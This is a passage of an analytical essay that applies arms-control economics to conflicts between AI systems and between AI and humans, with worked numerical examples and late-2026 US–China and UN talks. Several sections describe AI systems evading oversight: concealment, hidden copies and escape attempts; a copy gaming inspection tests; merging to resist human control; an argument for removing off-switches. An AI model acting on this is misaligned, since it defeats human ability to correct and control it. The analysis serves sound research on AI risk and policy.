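Clifton relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues. It shows that when parties have complete information, can make conditional commitments and can draw lots together, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. An unarmed peace with equal shares gives each system 5.0, compared with 4.6 from war. If each could commit to staying unarmed provided the other did the same, the cost of arming would give neither a reason to fight.

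An armed peace that never ends in war is also a costly conflict by this definition, since both sides would prefer to disarm. Private information could matter too, because an AI system can hardly see whether a rival is searching its software for flaws. But even if each side could see everything the other did, they would still need a way to commit to an agreement.

Clifton separately considers conflicts that are not costly to the parties, for instance because one wants to harm the other. A costly-peace war can look like this to an observer who compares it only with the armed peace. Spite makes a costly-peace war more likely because it narrows the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error. If each system counted a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of 0.5 to itself, the range would shrink to a third of its width. Clifton suggests that training could make systems spiteful if developers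 select those that score highest relative to their opponents.

Advanced systems might be much better than governments at making commitments, for example by letting rivals inspect copies of them or by building a joint successor. Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fail:

- Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that spends that time may fall behind its rivals.
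- Systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves.
- The facts that determine whether a very complex system will fight may be too hard to compute or verify.

The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI. If the systems in the example expected to be able to make a binding disarmament deal in three years, a war would save them at most three years of arms spending, or 0.24, however patient they were. A war that cost 0.6 would be worth fighting only if they were unable to commit for more than seven and a half years. A war in the early period would therefore be more likely to come from a power shift than from the cost of arming. The third reason could apply indefinitely, but Clifton's example of it is a rivalry between AI civilisations in the far future.

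Becoming better at making commitments can also make things worse. A system that can make its threats credible may make more of them, and two systems may commit to demands that can't both be met.

### Is preparing to bargain a form of arming?

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, covers the period before AI systems settle. Two systems, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each eventually commits to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Bargaining starts once each knows the other's program.

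Until then, each system can do one of three things at any moment. It can commit to limits on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or "prepare", which covers everything else, including thinking about strategy and developing new capabilities.

Some of this preparation is arming. Suppose the resource is worth 10 and a system loses 0.5 by preparing for a month. If only Alice prepares, it gets 6 instead of 5 and ends up 0.5 better off. If both prepare, each still gets 5 and has wasted 0.5. Alice's preparation fits this pattern if it spends the month learning to commit faster than Bob or building weapons that would make fighting a better alternative for it. Learning to verify Bob's commitments may not be arming, because it could save both of them from a fight.

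Preparation has no cost in the published model, so neither system could want to fight to stop paying for it. Adding a cost would still not reproduce an armed peace, because preparation ends once both systems have committed, and a fight would save only the cost of the remaining months. The model would resemble an armed peace if both systems kept putting off a commitment in the hope of better terms. Something similar could happen if Alice and Bob each closed its channel so that the other couldn't gain by committing first, since each could then take longer to learn what the other had decided.

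### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein argues that war between AI systems and humanity is a serious risk, with three main causes. One is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert test scores into odds of victory, the two sides have never fought, and they may analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, which amounts to assuming that humanity is certain to win.

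Another cause is that AI systems are likely to keep gaining power, perhaps in sudden jumps. Some obvious compromises would also shift power, such as letting a system improve itself a little, which would make it stronger, or having it accept an off-switch, which would make it weaker.

The remaining cause is a lack of natural limits on the fighting. Human armies sometimes spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Goldstein expects such a war could easily become total. That would raise both W and D, so its effect on the costly-peace condition is unclear.

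The cost of arming is not among these causes, nor is it in Goldstein's short survey of further causes, which covers rushed decisions, the kind of fear that leads to ethnic violence, and leaders who start a war to distract voters from lost jobs. But one of Goldstein's remedies would create such a cost. To prevent power shifts, he would limit the growth of AI capabilities and forbid AI systems to improve themselves. Both sides would then lose what more capable systems could have produced, and humans would have to enforce the limit every year. Such containment could come to cost more than a war, as Coe argued it did in Iraq.

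Humans would arm through monitoring, isolated computers, off-switches and limits on what AI systems may do. These measures count as arming only to the extent that people need them against a hostile system and not just a faulty one. AI systems would arm through concealment, hidden copies and attempts to gain influence. Each side's measures give the other a reason to do more. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes part of this cycle: an AI system's attempts to escape look dangerous, so people call for stricter safety measures. Stricter measures make escape more valuable to the system.

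*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) represents an AI system's net gain from confronting humans as a single number. If the gain is zero or more, conflict is the only equilibrium. The gain is higher for a system that expects an attack, and presumably also for one that lost much of its output to human restrictions.

Humans and an AI system would save different amounts by winning a war. If humans defeated one hostile system, companies would probably go on building others, and most of the safeguards would still be necessary. A victorious AI system would no longer need to hide, though it might have to guard against other AI systems. Suppose r is 0.09 if humans win and 0.02 if the AI system wins, and each side is equally likely to win. The average is 0.055, so a war would save 0.45 in the province example, which is less than the war would cost.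 A costly-peace war therefore seems less likely between an AI system and humans who keep building AI than between two AI systems.

### Contract and property rights

Salib (a legal scholar) and Goldstein propose raising the value of peace rather than the losses from war. In their basic model, humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

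This model counts weapons as a cost of attacking and assigns no cost to ignoring the other side. If both sides had to guard themselves in peacetime, peace would be worth less than 3,000. With these payoffs, armed peace would be worse than mutual attack only if guarding took more than two-thirds of what each side had.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would help. Such a right makes the AI system better off and humans worse off. For it to work, the AI system must get more than 1,000 by obeying, and humans must still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to meet both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

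"AI Rights for Human Safety" recommends giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. No court could enforce a treaty between humans and AI systems, because the winner of a war would control the courts, but a court could enforce an exchange of computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than an attack. Trading is then the better choice against a side that trades, but attacking is still the better choice against a side that attacks, so each side has to trust the other not to strike first.

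Trade that a war would cut off counts against war in the same way that arms spending counts for it. If trade is worth g a year to the two sides together, the condition becomes

D(A − r − g)/(1 − δ) > W.

In the province example, any g above 0.02 keeps the peace. At δ = 0.99, g would have to exceed 0.074, because a patient rival cares more about the arms spending it could avoid.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would simply require more exchanges, but more exchanges are not always enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that value next year at 0.9 of this year would meet this requirement with about 180 exchanges a year. A bigger problem is that the payoff from attacking is fixed at 5,000, however patient the attacker is. A real victor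 would use the captured resources every year. Patience would therefore make both victory and trade more valuable, and to deter an attack, trade would have to be worth more each year than the resources an attacker could seize.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. But those groups needed each other's goods and labour, and AI systems might not keep needing humans.

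The argument from comparative advantage is that even an AI system that is better than humans at everything could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because it could use the compute it saved for work it values more. This holds only if the AI system is short of something that people don't use, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up what it needs most, and it does better to seize the power supply.

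Mohseni's objection applies even if trade continues. In a bargain, each side can count on no more than it would get if the bargain failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI. A key quantity in Mohseni's model is how much the AI system could produce without human help. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. A system that doesn't care about people would then leave them that fifth only if it could produce less than 80% of its full output without them.

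To claim a decent share from an AI system that didn't need them at all, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that more capable systems will need people less. If this is right, people will come to depend on their ability to do damage, and disarming would weaken their claim. Mohseni concludes that trade can't replace alignment.

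*The case for AI property rights* argues that humans could be safe even if their labour were worthless, because AI systems would also rely on property rights and taking people's property would make the AI systems' own property less secure. The argument requires many AI systems that need protection from one another. Salib and Goldstein think that the first such system might act as a single decision-maker, even if it ran as millions of copies, in which case it would not need property law to deal with itself.

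Rights could also let an AI system become rich enough to stop needing or fearing humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would start almost at once, so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that the delayed war could be harder for humans to win. To prevent this, they would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They would also require the systems to report how they use their compute, and have humans invest in defences. These measures cost money every year, so the proposal would raise A as well as g. It would make peace more likely only if trade were worth more than the extra policing.

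Critics also worry that rights would make off-switches illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that the methods for balancing them could also decide when humans may shut down an AI system. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It treats humans' ability to turn off a superintelligent system as the system's main reason to take over, and would give such systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) and of the compute they need to exist. Giving up the off-switch would remove a threat to the AI system, but it would disarm only humans, who would then depend on the system's continuing need for them or on its goodwill.

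## Agreements that could lower the cost of peace

An agreement that cut arms spending enough would remove the reason for a costly-peace war. In the province example, where an armed peace costs 0.10 a year and a war is worth 9.2, the two states would only need to cut that cost below 0.08. Rivals seldom achieve even a cut of that size, and proposals to limit AI face the same obstacle that has defeated most attempts to limit older weapons.

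### Why arms limits are rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because inspections that could catch cheating can also make the inspected state easier to attack. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. A state therefore wants inspections that are thorough enough to catch its rival and harmless enough to accept at home, and sometimes no inspection meets both conditions. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, can't fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is keeping a limit by letting its rival inspect, and inspectors cost far less than armies.

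Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the United States and Iraq never found a cheaper arrangement than containment. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors even though it had little left to hide. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons work, also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide a laboratory. The CIA had agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

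### When a limit holds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it with better terms for as long as it detects no cheating. The promise holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k. G is how much better off the cheater would be after a success than after punishment, and S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the cheater could lose. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Even a successful cheater loses the reward, because its new weapons reveal the cheating.

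Suppose the two states in the province would fight without an agreement, and each would expect 4.6 from the war. An unarmed peace is worth 10 in total, so S is 10 − 2 × 4.6 = 0.8. A secret programme costs 0.05 a year and has a 20% chance of succeeding within the year. Success would raise the cheater's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%, which is worth about 3. The temptation to cheat is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.49, and inspectors must notice at least 60% of unfinished attempts each year to outweigh it. More frequent checks help because they leave a programme less time to succeed unnoticed. If the inspectors reported every three months, they would need to notice only about 14% of attempts each time.

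These figures assume that only one state might cheat and that it receives the whole saving. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both can arm. If the two states split the saving equally, each would have to detect about 34% of the other's attempts every three months, and even perfect yearly inspections would not be enough.

The agreement must also be safe for the inspected state. The inspecting state could use what it learns to attack, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. Both must do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, which in the example is possible only if inspections raise the inspecting state's chance of winning from 50% to no more than about 53%. Yearly inspections that caught 70% of attempts to arm secretly and raised that chance by two percentage points would work, but inspections that caught 95% and raised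 it by five points would not.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Negotiators in all three worried about what inspectors would see. But much of the evidence comes from what officials said, and a government that opposes a limit for other reasons can object that inspections would expose its secrets.

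### A limit that held for a while

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships. They needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would reveal a violation long before the ship was ready. Small excesses in tonnage could go unnoticed but made little difference.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Countries with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed to police such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain would not admit them at home. Its stocks of war material were so low that it feared France would stop believing in its promise of protection against Germany if inspectors revealed them. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much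 from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

The naval limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while spending on other arms continued. They ended because governments changed their aims. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Inspections could not have prevented that. But according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later work finds that political change can also help, because uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make adversaries more willing to agree.

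### What the proposals for AI would change

| Agreement | What it limits | How the sides check | Who pays | Effect on the condition for war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute or training runs | Large data centres or what they train | Chip records, satellites, inspections | Both lose AI services; the leader loses its lead | Lowers A if the lost services are worth little |
| Limits on military uses | Weapons that attack without human approval | Very little in peacetime | The state with the best autonomous weapons | May lower D; leaves A almost unchanged |
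| Joint development | Separate national projects | Staff from both sides in one project | Both, in shares they agree | Lowers A; may leave a higher r |
| Side payments | Nothing by themselves | As for the agreement they support | The side that gains more | Make a cut in A acceptable |
| Outside enforcement | Whatever the agreement limits | The enforcer's own inspectors | The enforcer and both rivals | Raises W; lowers A only if the rivals trust it |
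| Inspection of copies (AI systems) | Secret plans to arm or attack | Each system tests a copy of the other | Both, by exposing their weaknesses | Lowers A |
| Joint successor (AI systems) | The rivalry itself | Both check its design | Both give up control | Replaces A with r |

### Caps on compute

A large data centre, like a battleship, would be hard to hide. It takes a year or more to build, uses as much electricity as a city and needs chips that only a few factories can make. Satellites and sales records would reveal one without an inspector going inside. It is harder to check how the chips are used, as it was with factories that could make either airliners or bombers.

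Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. A ban on producing nuclear material would be easier to police than a ban on turning it into bombs, because reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, while the material could be made into bombs at many military bases. This supports MIRI's view that limits should begin at the chip factories.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how thousands of advanced chips are used. Some use security features built into the chips, some use separate devices that monitor the chips, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The researchers expect that states will eventually be able to verify an agreement, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

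Cold War inspections suggest how such devices could protect secrets. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, but then realised it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. An equivalent for AI might record short stretches of a training run and repeat them on a sealed computer that both sides trust. The inspectors would learn only whether the run matched what the state had declared.

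Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so a state could comply with a cap and still get ahead, or do the work on a few thousand uncounted chips. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty tries to address this by banning some research as well as large training runs, and would have the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks chips. MIRI accepts that new methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it does not exist. Research is also much harder to monitor than a data centre, so banning it would require the kind of inspection that states have usually refused.

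*The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to think that imperfect checks might be enough. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would, because winning is itself dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even then. Suppose a successful secret project in the province had a 20% chance of escaping control and leaving its owner with nothing. The gain from cheating would fall from 3 to about 1.5, and inspectors would need to detect only 13% of attempts a year. If the chance were 40%, there would be nothing to gain from cheating. The danger deters cheating only if leaders take it seriously.

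Under a cap, the two sides also lose whatever the missing data centres would have produced. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have made mechanised armies easy to police by banning all motor vehicles, but only by giving up cars and lorries. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat this as a general problem for limits on technology with valuable civilian uses.

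Suppose a cap on compute cut the province's arms bill from 0.10 to 0.04 but deprived the two states of services worth 0.05 a year. Peace would be worth 9.1, and they would still prefer war at 9.2, because the winner could lift the cap. If the winner would keep the cap anyway, to avoid an accident, the services would be lost after a war too, and war would be worth only 8.7. A cap that both sides want for safety is therefore much less likely to lead to war than one that exists only because they distrust each other.

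### Limits on military uses

A rule that a person must approve every attack would be easy to adopt but very hard to check. A drone that waits for a human command may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to be sure would also learn how to defeat the drone.

Some limits may not need inspectors, because neither side wants to do what the limits forbid. No government gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war by mistake. An agreement to prevent this would still be useful, because officers on each side would know what to expect from the other. *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), from Brookings, sets out an American and a Chinese view of which uses of AI in national security the two countries could treat as acceptable.

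A limit that both sides would observe anyway does not save them much money, however. Each could keep a human in charge and still buy millions of drones. The effect on war is probably more important, because if commanders have to approve each major operation, a sudden attack becomes slower and perhaps less decisive, which lowers D. A ban on using AI to track missile submarines would do more to preserve deterrence, and could save both sides the cost of new decoys and delivery systems. But much of the same technology is also used to find ordinary submarines, so each navy would have to give up a capability it values for other reasons.

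### Joint development

Rivals who build advanced AI together do not have to pay for two competing projects. If the two states in the province ran one project for 0.05 a year instead of two for 0.10, and spent another 0.02 monitoring each other, peace would be worth 9.3, slightly more than war. Supporters of international cooperation have proposed either a single international project or a worldwide moratorium.

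The danger of a joint project is that a partner learns everything and then leaves. In the worked example, a joint project raises both the chance that a breakout succeeds and the gain from it, since each partner starts from the best system in the world. A similar problem stopped the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union objected because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running.

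The partners could arrange the project so that neither side can use its results alone. They could divide the model's weights between two sites, or place the computers in a third country and require both governments to approve each use. That might work for a finished model, but the scientists would keep what they had learned, and a partner with enough chips of its own could train a similar model later. Joint development therefore seems to need a cap on compute outside the project, with inspections to enforce it.

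### Payments to the side that gives up more

Equal limits on arms can leave the stronger side worse off. Suppose an armed peace leaves 0.9 a year to divide, and State 1, which is ahead, gets 60% of it, or 0.54, while State 2 gets 0.36. A treaty that ended arming and made the two equal would give each 0.5, so State 1 would refuse it. If State 2 paid State 1 between 0.04 and 0.14 a year, both would gain from the treaty.

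State 1 might take the money and arm in secret, and unenforced payments led to little restraint in Reddmann's experiment. Yearly instalments reduce this problem. If State 2 paid 0.09 a year, the payments from next year onwards would be worth about 0.8 to State 1, and it would lose them if State 2 caught it arming. Money can also buy weapons, so access to AI services that the payer can switch off would be safer than cash or chips.

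The American and Chinese governments would each find it hard to justify paying the other. A trade, such as looser export controls in return for inspections, would be easier to defend, but looser controls are becoming less valuable to China. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought that China was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, the United States could still offer something useful, but China has already decided to spend heavily to avoid needing it.

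### Outside enforcement

No one is strong enough to force the United States or China to keep a treaty. This is less of a problem for weaker rivals, because a great power could promise to defend whichever of them keeps an agreement. Outsiders could still put some pressure on the great powers. The companies that make the most advanced chips and chip-making machines are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, and a treaty could require them to stop supplying a state that broke it. This threat would deter a country less if it made its own chips, and China would have little reason to trust the suppliers because they depend on American protection.

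An outside agency can also inspect on behalf of both sides. It could go anywhere but report only whether each state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would remove the conflict between openness and security if the states trusted the agency. They might not, given that a United Nations inspection team in Iraq had let in American spies. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited inspections instead. Inspectors had wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but no regular access to military bases, where they might have collected targets for an air strike. Critics saw a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran would have rejected a deal without it, and that imperfect inspection can be enough.

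### Agreements between AI systems

AI systems could inspect each other in a way that governments can't, because nobody can copy a president. Each system could give the other a copy of itself to run on an isolated computer and test in thousands of invented situations, including some in which cheating seemed safe. If the copy kept the treaty every time, the original probably would too.

However, a system that gives a rival a copy of itself to test also reveals a great deal. The rival could search the copy for flaws in the system's defences, or find out the worst terms the system would accept. An inspector on a military base poses the same problem, but it could be more severe with a copy, which might contain every secret the system has. The system might also hand over a copy that differs from the one it is running, or the copy might recognise the test and behave well only there.

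Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector can have its memory erased. Each system could send a program to examine a copy of the other on a sealed machine. The program would report whether the copy was likely to keep the treaty, and the machine would then erase both. This would protect secrets if both sides trusted the machine. The inspection would not show that the copy matched the original, so the systems would also need to check the hardware on which the originals ran. That is much like checking a data centre, and a system able to copy itself widely could have hardware that its rival did not know about.

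Two systems could go further and build a joint successor. They would agree on a goal that gave weight to what each wanted, check the design together and transfer their resources to the new system. Neither would then need to arm against the other. In the province example, a successor that needed only residual arms would be worth 9.8, or 4.9 to each side, compared with 4.6 from war.

Either system could hide something in the successor that would favour it later. This is harder if both can examine the whole design, but they might be unable to fully check a successor more capable than themselves. The transfer is also risky, because one side could seize what the other had handed over and then stop transferring its own resources. Smaller steps make this less attractive. If each system handed over a tenth of its half at a time, a cheat could take 0.5 at the start, more than the 0.3 it would gain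 by completing the deal. With steps of a twentieth, it could take only 0.25. Later, the successor would hold enough resources to enforce the agreement itself.

People have less reason than the AI systems do to welcome a merger. Two systems that had to guard against each other would have fewer resources for resisting human control, and a successor built from both would not need to divert resources this way. A merger could end the danger of war between the systems but make conflict with humans more likely.

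### Two ways an agreement can backfire

Lower ceilings save more money but make a breakout more valuable. A hidden site with 2,000 chips would triple a state's capacity under a cap of 1,000 but add only a fifth under a cap of 10,000. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of zero needs closer inspection than a limit of a hundred. The table shows this tradeoff for the province, assuming yearly inspections and a breakout that matters less as the ceiling rises.

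| Ceiling on combined arms | Value of peace | Cheater's chance of winning after a breakout | Share of attempts that inspectors must notice each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 9.7 | 60% | 11% |
| 0.06 | 9.4 | 53% | 0% |

Even under the highest of these ceilings, peace is better than a war worth 9.2. A treaty that let the rivals keep spending more than half of what they used to spend on arms would therefore remove the motive for war without any inspections. The rivals would give up some savings, but the agreement would be much harder to break. The chances of winning in the table are illustrative, and the pattern would be weaker if even a large arsenal left a state open to sudden defeat.

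An agreement can also make war more expensive without making peace cheaper. A promise by outside powers to cut off trade with whichever state attacks would work like the sanctions on the province, which kept the peace but left the two states worse off than the war would have. To avoid leaving them worse off, the agreement would also have to cut their arms bill to 0.08 or less. Even without that cut, their neighbours and the people who would have had to fight might welcome the agreement.

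An arms treaty may not lower the cost of peace if rivals move their spending to whatever it leaves out, as the naval powers did between the wars. A cap on training runs could push money into drones, cyberweapons or large stocks of chips, and total arms spending might return to its earlier level. Negotiators who want to lower the cost of peace should therefore look at each side's total spending, even though a treaty can only limit the parts that someone can count.

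### Where official talks stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about spending less on it. At their September summit the two presidents agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not imply a treaty on superintelligence.

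Shortly before the summit, American and Chinese security experts had urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In November Bessent said that the United States wanted a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks and an exchange of standards for testing models, the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Such measures could prevent an accidental war, but they would not lower the cost of arming.

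Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the same week, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

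A United Nations conference in Geneva decided on 21 November to develop rules for autonomous weapons by 2028. The governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord and did not decide whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel, all large producers of arms, opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under a weapons convention ratified by 128 countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a limit, including the states with the most to give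 up.
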